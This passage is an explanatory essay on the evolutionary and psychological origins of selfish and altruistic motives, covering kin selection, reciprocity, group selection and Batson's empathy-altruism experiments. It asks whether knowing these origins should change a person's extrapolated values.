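# The Origins of Selfish and Altruistic Values and What They Imply for Extrapolated Values

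## The question and the terms it needs

Most people care more about their own welfare than about a stranger's, and most also care about some other people for those people's sake. Evolutionary biologists ask why these tendencies spread through ancestral populations, and psychologists ask how an individual mind comes to have them. Since Darwin's time, philosophers have also asked whether knowing what caused our values should change them. This question is hardest to avoid for theories whose standard is what a person would value if she knew more and reasoned better, because she would then know the causes of her values.

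Suppose a woman called Mara learns two facts about herself. The first is that she favours herself over other people because ancestors with that inclination left more descendants, so the genes behind it spread. The second is that she pities her small companion robot when someone shuts it in a cupboard because her mind responds to its large eyes. Should either fact change what she would value after full reflection?

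Anyone who wants Mara's pity to go because eyes are a poor guide to suffering must also explain why her self-concern may stay, since the number of descendants her ancestors left is a poor guide to whose welfare matters. The pity looks like a slip while the self-concern looks like part of who she is, and there may be a good reason to treat them differently. Looking for one requires care with the words "selfish" and "altruistic", which have different meanings in biology and philosophy. Popular writing about human nature often switches between those meanings without noting the change.

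### Egoistic and altruistic motives

The philosophers' sense concerns what a person wants in the end. John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues give an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (2025). Someone wants an espresso and believes the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief cause a new desire to go to that bar. The new desire is instrumental, meaning that she has it because she thinks satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. If every desire were instrumental, the chain of desires would be circular or endless. So there must be some things a person wants for their own sake, and the desires for these are called final or, more commonly, "ultimate".

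An egoistic motive is a final desire for one's own good, and an altruistic motive is a final desire for another's. Suppose Mara takes her child to the dentist. Her motive could be either kind, and someone watching her in the waiting room couldn't tell which. If she wants the tooth fixed only because a child with a toothache would keep her awake, her motive is egoistic, even if the child benefits. If she wants her child to be free of pain and has no further reason for wanting this, her motive is altruistic.

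Psychological egoism is the claim that all final desires are self-interested. The traditional opposing view is weaker, holding only that some final desires are for another person's well-being. Doris and colleagues point out that both could be false. Bishop Butler noticed in the eighteenth century that a vengeful person may want her enemy to suffer, which is not a desire for the enemy's good and need not be a desire for her own good. Wanting great works of art to survive and wanting to do one's duty are other examples. Some desires are hard to classify, such as a person's wish to be the one who relieves her friend's suffering.

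Mara can have a desire of her own that aims at someone else's good. One quick argument for egoism, that she always serves herself because she does only what *she* wants, rests on confusing whose desire it is with what the desire is for. Joel Feinberg cleared up this confusion in 1958. In *Philosophical Egoism* (2010), Schmid keeps the two claims apart by reserving the title phrase, which he takes from Martin Hollis, for the thesis that people act only on their own desires. Schmid doubts even this thesis. He argues that when someone moves along a park bench to make room, the other person's wish to sit down may motivate her directly, without her having a separate desire that he sit. He may be right about the bench, but Mara's own desire for her child's health would still be altruistic in the sense that matters here.

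### Biological altruism

Biologists use the same words in a different sense. Samir Okasha's *Biological Altruism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) defines altruism by its effects on reproductive fitness, meaning the expected number of offspring. Behaviour is biologically altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the actor intends. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns its companions but draws the predator's attention to itself. A sterile worker ant, which leaves no offspring and spends its life helping the queen to reproduce, is as altruistic as an animal can be in this sense, though it presumably doesn't intend to help.

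Motive and fitness effect can therefore combine in four ways.

| Motive | Act lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's | Act raises the actor's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | A couple adopt an unrelated child for the child's sake and have none of their own | A mother feeds her own child because she wants it to be well |
| Egoistic | A man smokes because he enjoys it | A man keeps the last food in a famine because he wants to live |

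Okasha gives adoption as an example of behaviour that looks anomalous in terms of fitness, since the parents help a child who is usually unrelated to them and stand to gain little in return. Schmid takes the smoker example from the economist Ernst Fehr, and it fits the least well of the four. The smoker helps others reproduce only by removing himself as a competitor for resources, and the effect on his own fitness may be slight because much of the damage from smoking comes late in life. Still, the example shows that a person can lower his own fitness by doing what pleases him. Many acts fit none of the four cells, since a kind act may not change anyone's fitness.

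The mother is the important case for Mara. Okasha reports Elliott Sober's argument that parents like this mother show why evolution need not have made people egoists. If good care helps children survive, parents who really want their children to be well will tend to spread more of their genes than parents who only pretend to care. Selection can therefore favour an altruistic motive because it increases the fitness of those who have it. Selection may not have produced such a motive, though, since a parent who cared only for the warm feeling that a thriving child gives her might do nearly as well.

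The phrase "selfish genes" obscures the point. Genes do not try to do anything, as Richard Dawkins, who made the phrase famous, admits. Calling a gene selfish in his sense describes how copies of it became more common, and the same kind of description fits every heritable trait that evolves by natural selection. If that were enough to make a motive selfish, only traits that natural selection cannot produce could be called altruistic. So the fact that love for children helped the genes of Mara's ancestors spread does not show that her own love is disguised self-interest.

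Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz classify desires by how they arose as well as by what they aim at. As Doris and colleagues describe the scheme, a person may have a final desire for another's welfare that she acquired because such desires brought her rewards. The desire still counts as altruistic, but of a "non-classical" kind with a taint of egoism. The scheme records something real about where desires come from, but the plainer usage is safer for Mara's purposes. She wants to know whether a value's source can make it worse, and the word "taint" already suggests that it does.

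### Selection history and psychological mechanism

Mara learned two different kinds of fact. The fact about her ancestors is part of the selection history of her self-concern, which explains why the trait spread through a population. The fact about the eyes concerns a psychological mechanism, the process in her mind that produces the pity. An evolved motive has both a history and a mechanism, and she can know one without knowing the other. She has not yet learned what happens in her mind when she puts herself first, or why a response to eyes would have spread among her ancestors.

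A behaviour's selection history and its mechanism can also lead to different predictions. Okasha mentions birds that care for whatever young are in their nests. The habit could spread because young in a bird's nest are usually its relatives, but the bird responds to the nest and need not be able to recognise a relative. If a cuckoo lays an egg there, the bird feeds the unrelated chick, which someone who knew only the selection history would not expect.

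Mara's robot may be like the cuckoo. Perhaps a response to eyes spread because things with eyes were nearly always people or animals, and now a manufactured object triggers it. That alone would not make her pity a mistake. The history of the nest explains what feeding the young did for the bird's ancestors, but it is a further claim that feeding ought to serve that purpose. A mother who learned that her devotion to an adopted child came from a mechanism that spread by helping genetic relatives would be unlikely to think she had been loving the wrong child. If Mara's pity is harder to justify than that devotion, the reason is more likely to be something about the robot, such as its having no feelings, than that the mechanism is working outside the conditions in which it spread.

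### Idealised values and Mara's weights

An idealised agent is a hypothetical version of a person who is better informed and reasons better. An extrapolation is a specified process that leads from the actual person to that version, and her extrapolated values are those she would hold at the end. pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, in *Value Extrapolation*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, include full information about the origins of our motivations among the ideal conditions. On that definition, the idealised Mara cannot decline to learn where her motivations came from. They also expect extrapolation to simplify human values by eliminating "artifacts", but it is hard to say what counts as one, and whether Mara's pity or her self-concern does.

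To illustrate how much depends on the answer, suppose Mara's final desires give weight 1 to a unit of her own welfare, 0.5 to a unit of her child's, 0.02 to a unit of a stranger's, and 0.05 to a unit of what she takes to be the companion robot's. These weights cover only what she wants for its own sake, so if she also hopes her child will look after her in old age, that instrumental hope adds nothing to the 0.5.

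With these weights, she would give up one unit of her own welfare if doing so gave her child more than 2 units, the robot more than 20, or a stranger more than 50. She would also rather spare the robot one unit of apparent distress than spare a stranger two units of real distress, and this preference might embarrass her.

Rational egoism is the view that one has reason to promote only one's own good. If an idealised Mara came to accept it and her desires followed, she would change the last three weights to 0. If she instead came to accept universal benevolence, the principle that each individual's good counts equally, and her desires followed, she would change them all to 1, provided that the robot has a good at all. She might also examine her history and change nothing.

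Which of these happens matters to anyone who treats idealised values as a standard. If the right choice for Mara is the one her idealised self would want her to make, then some choices will be right under an extrapolation that keeps the 50 to 1 ratio between herself and a stranger, and wrong under one that doesn't. The actual Mara is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the procedure treats what she learns about herself. Proposals for whole populations face the same difficulty, including coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on.

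### The question since Darwin

Charles Darwin supplied an early version of the problem in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do. Henry Sidgwick, the utilitarian philosopher who never reconciled rational egoism with universal benevolence, replied in 1872 that a superior bee would "aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin doubted this in a footnote to his revised edition, citing human infanticide. The superior bee is in effect an idealised agent, but Sidgwick's later position suggests that if it did reach a milder view, it would not do so by studying its ancestry. Lillehammer recounts in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that Sidgwick argued in 1876 that the theory of evolution had "little or no bearing upon ethics",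 because all the competing moral principles have natural origins, so having one cannot distinguish the true principles from the false. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, returned to the problem in two forum posts of 2011, but he asked about values, whereas the Victorians had mostly asked about the credibility of moral beliefs. *Where do selfish values come from?* concerns whether a person should keep or undo the changes that made her favour herself. *What if sympathy depends on anthropomorphizing?* concerns whether people are less moved by another's good or harm the better they understand how the other works.

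Mara first has to trace her values to natural selection, as far as the evidence allows, and then trace her concern for others to a mechanism in her own mind. Once she has identified the mechanism, she can test whether her sympathy depends on anthropomorphising, which means attributing human-like mental states to something whether or not it has them, and she can ask how a mind comes to favour itself. After that it makes sense to decide whether an origin can undermine a value, and whether an argument that undermined her self-concern would also undermine her altruism. The final choice is about the extrapolation itself, including what an idealised Mara does with a value once she has traced it, and what happens when billions of other people, each with weight 1 on somebody different, go through the same procedure.

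## Tracing a value to natural selection

To trace a value to natural selection, Mara needs to identify a trait that some of her ancestors had, a rival trait that others had instead, and a reason why those with the first trait passed on more copies of the genes behind it. Saying that the value probably helped her ancestors isn't enough. In the case of self-concern, animals that did not bother to eat or run from predators left few young, so their indifference died out.

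Helping others is harder to explain. If only some of the vervet monkeys in a group give alarm calls, the quiet ones get the warnings without the risk of calling, so they should leave more young in each generation until no callers remain. Biologists have several models of how helping could spread anyway. They differ in why the benefits would go often enough to carriers of the genes that cause helping. The models describe behavior, so "concern" for someone can mean, for now, a readiness to give something up or take a risk for that individual, whatever the motive.

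### Kin selection

In 1964, William Hamilton explained how helping relatives could evolve by pointing out that relatives tend to carry the same genes. His rule takes a few steps to derive in a simplified population, where each individual either carries a helping gene or doesn't and passes its type on to its offspring. Let p be the fraction of the population that carries the gene. Suppose one carrier helps a relative, and as a result the carrier has c fewer offspring and the relative has b more.

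Extra offspring raise the gene's frequency only if their parent is likelier than average to carry it. The helper certainly carries it, which is 1 − p above the average, so losing c offspring lowers the frequency in proportion to c(1 − p). The relative is a less certain case. With probability r, the coefficient of relationship, helper and relative both inherited copies of a single gene in a shared ancestor. Failing that, the relative carries the gene with the ordinary probability p. The total probability is r + (1 − r)p, which exceeds the average by r(1 − p), so the b extra offspring raise the frequency in proportion to br(1 − p). The gene spreads if the gain is larger than the loss, and dividing both by 1 − p leaves

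rb > c.

The value of r is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for first cousins. Take an act with b = 3 and c = 1. If the recipient is a full sibling, rb is 1.5, which is more than c, so the helping gene spreads. If the recipient is a first cousin, rb is 0.375, so the gene declines. With c = 1, a gene for helping first cousins would spread only if b were more than 8.

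The derivation shows that a gene for helping spreads only when the help goes to individuals who are more likely than average to carry it. A stranger is exactly as likely as average to carry it, so r is 0 and no benefit to the stranger is large enough for the gene to spread. This is why r isn't close to 1 for everybody, even though any two humans share nearly all their genes.

Kin selection predicts that animals will help relatives more than non-relatives, and close relatives most. Okasha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports good evidence for both predictions. In various bird species, "helper" birds are much more likely to help relatives raise young than to help an unrelated pair, and Japanese macaques tend to defend close kin from attack. Mara's devotion to her child fits this pattern, but the small concern she has for strangers needs a different explanation.

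### Reciprocity

Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping between unrelated individuals can spread if those who receive help later return it. The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T = 5 and the other receives nothing. In a single round, a player receives more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

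Now suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Someone who keeps cooperating expects 3 now, 3δ from the next round, 3δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Someone who defects now gets T once and P in every round that follows, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

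R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

and multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). For these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At exactly 0.5 both policies yield 6. If the chance of another round is 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and defecting 14, but if it is 0.2 the defector comes out ahead, by 5.25 to 3.75.

So the model favours concern for neighbours and companions, but not for a traveller one will never meet again or anyone too weak to repay. It is also better at explaining how cooperation lasts than how it starts, because a lone cooperator among permanent defectors loses the first round and gains nothing afterwards. Okasha (2013), in *Notes to Biological Altruism*, points out that reciprocity can evolve even without individual recognition if each animal deals with only one or a few others in its life.

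It is debatable whether reciprocity explains biological altruism, because the cooperator gains over the whole series of rounds. An act that seems to reduce the actor's fitness at the time may raise it over a lifetime. This hardly matters to Mara, who wants to know where her concern came from. A readiness to help friends could have spread through reciprocity whatever biologists call it.

### Partner choice

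In Trivers's account, a cooperator can respond to bad treatment only by refusing to cooperate. In many human interactions, someone treated badly can also leave and find a better partner, which gives people a reason to be generous before anyone has been generous to them.

Suppose two hunters together bring in 10 units of food and a hunter alone brings in 2. One hunter is known to split the catch evenly, so somebody joins him every day and he averages 5. Another keeps 7, and since other people have better options, somebody joins him only one day in four. He averages 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 2, or 3.25. If the others could not find out how he divides a catch, or had nobody else to hunt with, he would average 7 and greed would spread. Partner choice therefore favours fair hunters only when people can compare partners and switch. Under those conditions, it may also favour some kindness to strangers,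 because a stranger may be watching or may become a partner.

Experiments with money fit these models loosely. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer. *Altruism and morality* (Hodgson, 2025), a critique of the economists' assumption that people maximise utility, describes cross-cultural studies in which play rarely ended that way. Accepting low offers invites more of them, so a history of reciprocity or partner choice could explain the refusals. But the same studies found that play varied significantly between cultural settings, which suggests that people learn at least part of what they consider an acceptable offer.

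### Group selection

Darwin had a different explanation for human self-sacrifice. He thought a tribe with many members who were ready to aid each other would defeat most other tribes, even if its bravest members left fewer children than their companions. Biologists mostly turned against this idea in the 1960s because of what Richard Dawkins later called "subversion from within". A selfish individual in a group of altruists receives help without giving any and so leaves more young than they do, and individuals reproduce much faster than groups. In 1998, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson revived a form of group selection, using an equation due to George Price that shows when selection between groups can outweigh selection within them.

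In the form that van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, gives it, the Price equation is

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp).

Here w is fitness, p is the frequency of the trait, and a bar marks an average over the population. The left side is the change in the trait's average frequency, multiplied by average fitness. The covariance measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with having more offspring, and the last term measures how much offspring differ from their parents. If w and p describe whole groups instead of individuals, the covariance measures selection between groups, and the last term measures change within them.

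Suppose two groups have 100 members each. One has 80 altruists and the other has 20, and the rest are selfish. Everyone has a baseline of 2 offspring. Being an altruist reduces that number by 1, and every member of a group gains offspring equal to 5 times the fraction of altruists in it. In the first group, altruists have 5 offspring each and selfish members have 6. In the second, altruists have 2 and selfish members have 3.

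| | Altruists before | Offspring of altruists | All offspring | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 400 | 520 | 77% |
| Second group | 20% | 40 | 280 | 14% |
| Both together | 50% | 440 | 800 | 55% |

The share of altruists falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more altruists grows faster. In Price's equation, selection between groups contributes 0.36 and selection within them contributes −0.16. The sum is 0.20, and dividing it by the average fitness of 4 gives the rise of 0.05. If each group had started with 50 altruists, the between-group term would have been 0 and altruism would have declined. If the two groups never mixed and re-formed, selfish members would eventually take over both.

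Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. For a trait with simple additive effects, r is the covariance between an individual's trait and that of the individuals whose help it receives, divided by the variance of the trait. In this population, r is 0.36. With b = 5 and c = 1, rb − c is 0.8, and multiplying by the variance of 0.25 gives 0.20 again. Okasha reports that the newer form of group selection is mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases. Both require help to go disproportionately to other helpers. Kinship is the most important way this happens in practice, but a gene that made its carriers both helpful and fond of a certain feeding ground would have the same effect.

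### The dispute over kin selection

Eminent biologists have attacked Hamilton's rule. In *The Evolution of Eusociality*, published in *Nature*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) challenged the theory behind it on its standard example, the insect colonies in which some individuals give up reproducing to raise the offspring of others. The paper was a shock partly because the entomologist E. O. Wilson had changed his mind. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, writes that Wilson had been one of the theory's main proponents and that 137 biologists signed one of the replies.

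Nowak and his co-authors claimed that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011), in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, replied that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". An individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproductive success, excluding any that is due to others' help, plus its effects on the reproductive success of others, each multiplied by r. The two sides disagreed mostly because they meant different things by b and c.

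Okasha gives an example that shows this, though he uses it for another purpose. Animals interact once, in pairs. Two selfish partners have a fitness of 5 each, and two altruists have 11 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish animal has 20 and the altruist has 0. Helping a selfish partner therefore lowers an animal's fitness by 5, and having an altruist as a partner raises a selfish animal's fitness by 15. With r = 1/2, the benefit is weighted to 7.5, which is more than 5, so the rule implies that altruism should spread until every animal is an altruist.

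The simple rule fails in this case because costs and benefits do not just add up. If they did, two altruists would have 15 each, but they have 11. If p is the fraction of altruists, an altruist's partner is another altruist with probability 1/2 + p/2, so altruists average 11(1/2 + p/2). A selfish animal's partner is an altruist with probability p/2, so selfish animals average 5 + 15(p/2). The two averages are equal when p is 1/4, and altruists do better than selfish animals below that level and worse above it.

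Defenders of the rule's generality answer this by redefining b and c as the slopes of a straight line fitted to the current population. The slopes then change with p, and the rule always gives the correct direction of selection. But it no longer predicts anything because, as *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) explains, a biologist has to know how the trait's frequency changed before fitting the line. Van Veelen instead adds a term for each way in which the effects are not additive. For Okasha's animals, that means an interaction benefit of −4, with its own coefficient of relatedness, and the longer rule gives the correct limit of 1/4. Hamilton's original rule is then the special case in which effects are additive. This seems the right way to settle the dispute over generality, because it explains why each side could find examples that supported its view.

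Other parts of the dispute continue. Why Evolution Is True's *Big dust-up about kin selection* (2011), a blog post by one of the 137, maintains that the theory has produced verified predictions, and quotes the critics' denial that anyone has tested it in many contexts. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) defends the theory against a more recent proposal to count the help an animal receives as well as the help it gives. If a bird helps at a nest and later has helpers of its own, crediting it with both kinds of help counts some chicks twice.

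Mara can leave most of this to the biologists. The critics do not deny that relatedness matters. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) report in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that the critics say they meant only that when relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species become eusocial. This does not undermine the explanation of why parents favour their own children, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to calculate exactly how much a parent should care, since that calculation depends on effects being additive.

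### Cultural selection

The Price equation works for norms as well as genes. If p is the fraction of a band's members who follow a rule of sharing meat, and copying or teaching takes the place of inheritance, the calculation is the same. A norm can also spread much faster than a gene. Cofnas (2020) observes in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* that natural selection cannot explain why moral beliefs sometimes change quickly, or why they can differ greatly between groups that separated only a few generations ago.

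Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the best-known theory of this kind, in which people copy one another according to certain learning biases while selection acts on individuals and groups with different norms. Cofnas thinks this makes moral norms sound too voluntary. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that from at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, coalitions of the majority imposed rules on everyone else to promote the common good. Enforcing these rules could also have changed people's genes. If a band drives out members who steal meat, those who find the rule easy to keep will leave more children, and over many generations people may come to have something like a conscience. Boehm calls this social selection. Unlike ordinary natural selection, it involves people making rules with some purpose in mind, which could matter for later arguments.

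### Why the result is partial concern

In the models, natural selection can favour some altruism, so evolution need not have made people egoists. A parent unwilling to make sacrifices for her children would have left few surviving descendants, and someone who never returned favours would have lost his companions. But selection does not favour impartiality. Someone who gave up 1 unit of reproductive success whenever a stranger could gain 1.1 would benefit the population on average, but the genes behind her generosity would become rarer, because the strangers would be no more likely than anyone else to carry them.

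In the models, selection favours concern for oneself, one's kin and one's partners, in unequal amounts. Cofnas reports that Roger Crisp, replying to philosophers who treat egoism as the evolved attitude, thinks selection would favour "something like kin altruism, which is neither egoistic nor impartially benevolent". Group selection extends concern to more people, but still not to everyone. In Darwin's version, mutual devotion within a tribe spreads because it helps the tribe defeat its neighbours.

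Mara's weights roughly fit this pattern, but the models don't determine the exact numbers. The 0.02 she gives a stranger might come from partner choice, a rule she learned at school, or both.

### Where impartial concern could have come from

Some people accept that a stranger's welfare matters as much as their own, and a few give away most of what they have because of it. If natural selection did not favour this value directly, it must have arisen some other way.

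Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think universal benevolence is a by-product of the ability to reason. On their account, selection favoured this ability because it helped our ancestors solve practical problems, but it turned out to have other uses, such as higher mathematics. A person who can ask why her own pain matters may notice that the answer applies equally to a stranger's. Their main evidence is that thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist traditions independently arrived at similar principles, expressed as the Golden Rule. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also claim that we grasp a moral truth through this reasoning, and they use the contrast with self-interest to argue against egoism, but someone could accept their history without accepting either claim.

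Cofnas doubts that the principles are similar enough. Jesus's Golden Rule is about people, not all sentient beings, and does not tell anyone to maximise the good impartially. Cofnas says that Jeremy Bentham first stated the impartial principle explicitly, in England in 1780, and that most philosophers still reject the utilitarian ethics that usually goes with it. If he is right, there is less agreement to explain, and a history of how the idea arose in one intellectual community might be enough. He also explains the wider spread of liberal values culturally, arguing that many people gain from them and that people empathise with others more easily as their societies grow richer and less violent.

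Partner choice might also explain impartial concern as a signal. Mara may show her neighbours that she would be a generous partner by giving to people who can do nothing for her. If so, people should be more impartial when others are watching, and should prefer kinds of impartiality that show a lot of generosity for little sacrifice. But a thoroughly impartial person makes a rather poor friend. She would leave a friend in need as soon as two strangers needed her slightly more, so anyone choosing a partner would do better with somebody loyal. Signalling may explain much of what people say about humanity, but it less convincingly explains why somebody would give anonymously and live modestly to do it.

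These accounts can be combined. A few people might reason their way to the principle, and others might learn it from them, with some repeating it because it sounds good. A mixture of reasoning and culture seems most likely, because the idea was made explicit only recently, yet people in many places find it hard to dismiss once they have heard it. This is a guess about history, and there is little evidence for it.

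### Mistakes in building a selection history

The most common mistake is to infer a selfish motive from a "selfish" gene. Even careful biologists write as if animals had plans. Wild and West, modelling an animal that leaves its birthplace, describe it as having had a "change of heart", then add that the language is only a device. A subtler mistake of the same kind is to conclude that Mara loves her child as a vehicle for half her genes, because her weight of 0.5 on the child happens to equal the r of 1/2 between parent and child in Hamilton's rule. But r multiplies effects on numbers of offspring, whereas her weights multiply welfare. If she were past childbearing, a sacrifice might not reduce her number of offspring at all, and under the rule selection would favour almost any help she could give, though her love need not have changed.

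A history can also be plausible without anyone having tested it. Cofnas borrows the term "how-possibly explanation" for an account that combines well-established general laws with guesses about the conditions in which they operated. He applies it to the philosopher Sharon Street's claim that evolutionary biology powerfully explains judgements such as the one that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Kin selection would dispose each parent to favour *her own* children, or whoever shows the usual signs of being hers. The judgement that *everyone* should favour their own children has a different content and needs a further explanation. Street also suggests that if humans had evolved like lions, whose males kill the cubs of a new mate, we would judge the killing of children very differently. Cofnas replies that the mothers, the children and the previous fathers would all object,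 for reasons that evolution explains equally well. He mentions tentative evidence that male chimpanzees routinely kill infants too, and says that humans may have inherited a similar tendency, yet no human society tolerates such killing.

An evolutionary explanation of a value is worth relying on only if some possible observation would count against it. Kin selection, for example, would be in doubt if helper birds preferred the nests of strangers. A story about ancestral conditions that would account equally well for kindness and for cruelty does not meet this standard. Hodgson objects to utility maximisation for the same reason, since nobody can observe utility and an economist can always posit a preference that fits what a person did.

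The remaining mistake is to look for the evolutionary function of a trait that selection never favoured. None of Mara's ancestors left more children by pitying robots, because there were no robots, so any account of how selection favoured pity for robots would be false. If selection favoured anything here, it was the response to eyes, and the pity is a by-product. Impartial concern may similarly be a by-product of the ability to reason.

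## Tracing altruism to a psychological mechanism

The models of selection explain why a readiness to help could spread, but not what the helper wants. If Mara helps a stranger who has fallen in the street, she may want the stranger to be well, or she may want to stop feeling upset or avoid feeling guilty later. She may not know which, because people are often wrong about their own motives. Psychologists have therefore looked for situations in which these motives would make people behave differently.

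### The empathy–altruism hypothesis

Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, ran many of the best-known experiments. His *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) uses La Rochefoucauld to represent the usual Western view that even the most disinterested love is a bargain from which the lover expects to gain. Batson's alternative is the empathy–altruism hypothesis. According to Batson and Shaw's *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), empathic emotion evokes a motivation whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person for whom one feels it. By empathic emotion they mean feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, not the ability to guess what someone is thinking.

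According to the hypothesis, Mara sees the stranger as a friend, as familiar or as like herself, which leads her to imagine the stranger's point of view. This makes her feel sympathy, which produces a final desire for the stranger's trouble to end. Mara will probably feel better once it does, and Batson accepts this because her relief can be a side effect of getting what she wanted without being the thing she wanted.

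*Altruism*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, lists three egoistic alternatives to altruism as an explanation for why people who feel sympathy help. They might want to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, avoid punishments such as guilt and disapproval, or gain rewards such as praise and pride. People can reach each of these goals without helping, so an experimenter can offer participants another way to reach the goal and see whether they still help.

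### The Elaine experiments

Batson and colleagues published two experiments of this kind in 1981. Each participant, a woman studying psychology, watched a videotape that she believed was a live closed-circuit broadcast of another student, Elaine. Elaine was trying to recall numbers while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, and she was plainly suffering. After the second trial, she told the assistant that she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence as a child, and that even mild shocks had upset her since. The assistant then suggested that the participant might be willing to take Elaine's place.

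The experimenters had told half of the observers that they would watch only the first two trials. If one of these women refused, she could leave without seeing more of Elaine's suffering, so escape was easy. The experimenters had told the others that they would have to watch all the remaining trials, which made escape difficult.

The first experiment varied observers' sympathy by changing how similar Elaine seemed to them. Before the shocks began, each observer read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either much like the observer's own or very different. In the second experiment, every observer took a harmless capsule that she believed was a drug. Some heard that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they could attribute their sympathy to the capsule and tended to see their reaction to Elaine as mainly distress. The others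 heard that it would make them uneasy, so they tended to see their reaction as mainly sympathy.

The table gives the share who agreed to take the shocks. Each cell represents 11 women in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

| Experiment and escape | Low sympathy | High sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| First, easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| First, difficult escape | 64% | 82% |
| Second, easy escape | 33% | 83% |
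| Second, difficult escape | 75% | 58% |

If observers helped only to relieve their own distress, more of them should have refused when they could easily leave. The women with low sympathy behaved this way. In the first experiment, 7 of 11 helped when escape was difficult, but only 2 of 11 when it was easy. Among the women with high sympathy, making escape easy did not reduce helping in either experiment. Most of these women chose to take the shocks even when they could easily leave, which would have spared them from watching Elaine suffer but would not have ended her suffering.

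These numbers are small, and the drop from 83% to 58% in the second experiment is a difference of three people, too few to build a theory on. But In-Mind reports more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic, and in these too, people with little sympathy helped less when escape was easy.

A stronger objection is that the women would still remember Elaine after leaving the room, and those with strong sympathy might have expected the memory to trouble them for days. In 2009, Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget a person's plea for help and others that they would remember it. Participants with strong sympathy still helped when they expected to forget. Their help is therefore unlikely to be explained by a wish to relieve their own distress, though other egoistic motives remain possible.

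### Guilt and reward

Batson's group tested the other rival explanations in a similar way. To test whether guilt explained the helping, they gave people an excuse not to help by telling them that most people asked before them had refused. The excuse reduced helping among people who felt little sympathy but had much less effect on those who felt a lot. To test whether reward explained it, they told some participants that somebody else had already solved the other person's problem. Someone who wants the credit for helping should be disappointed, yet people with strong sympathy were about as pleased as when they had solved the problem themselves.

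That test does not rule out one possible reward, sharing in the other person's relief, because someone could want this whoever provides the help. In 1991, Batson and colleagues therefore let people choose between hearing more about the person in need and hearing about something else, and varied the stated chance that the person would have improved. Anyone hoping to share the joy should have been most eager to hear more when improvement was most likely, but people with strong sympathy did not show this pattern.

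Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, had earlier proposed an egoistic explanation himself. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), he, Brown and colleagues criticize the whole series of experiments for ruling out egoistic motives one at a time, each in a different situation. People might help to relieve sadness in one experiment and to avoid guilt in another, so ruling out sadness in the second would not rule out egoism there.

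The criticism is logically fair, but relying on it weakens the case for egoism. Defenders of egoism have to assume that some self-interested motive is present in every experiment with strong sympathy, and they have to propose a different one whenever experimenters control for the last. They can always do this, but the hypothesis that people with strong sympathy want the other person to be well predicts the same result in all of these experiments. This seems a good reason to prefer it, though it isn't proof.

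### Whether sympathy merges self and other

Cialdini and colleagues also offered a rival explanation. They suggest that people who take another's perspective come to see part of themselves in that person, a feeling they call "oneness". If Mara sees herself in the stranger, helping the stranger may be a way of helping herself.

In their first study, 90 students imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member had just lost their apartment. They chose how much they would help from seven options, ranging from nothing to a rent-free home. They also rated their sympathy, distress and sadness. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say how far they would use "we" to describe the relationship. The average scores were as follows.

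| | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help offered | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| Sympathy | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Oneness | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

When sympathy was the only predictor, each additional point of it went with 0.90 more points on the helping scale. Sympathy still predicted helping when the researchers held distress and sadness constant, but when they also held oneness constant, the increase per point fell to 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. Oneness accounted for 30% of the variation in helping that no other measure explained, and sympathy for less than half of 1%. The same pattern appeared in a second study, about a person who had died and left two children, and in a third, of 263 students, even when the person in need only wanted to make a phone call.

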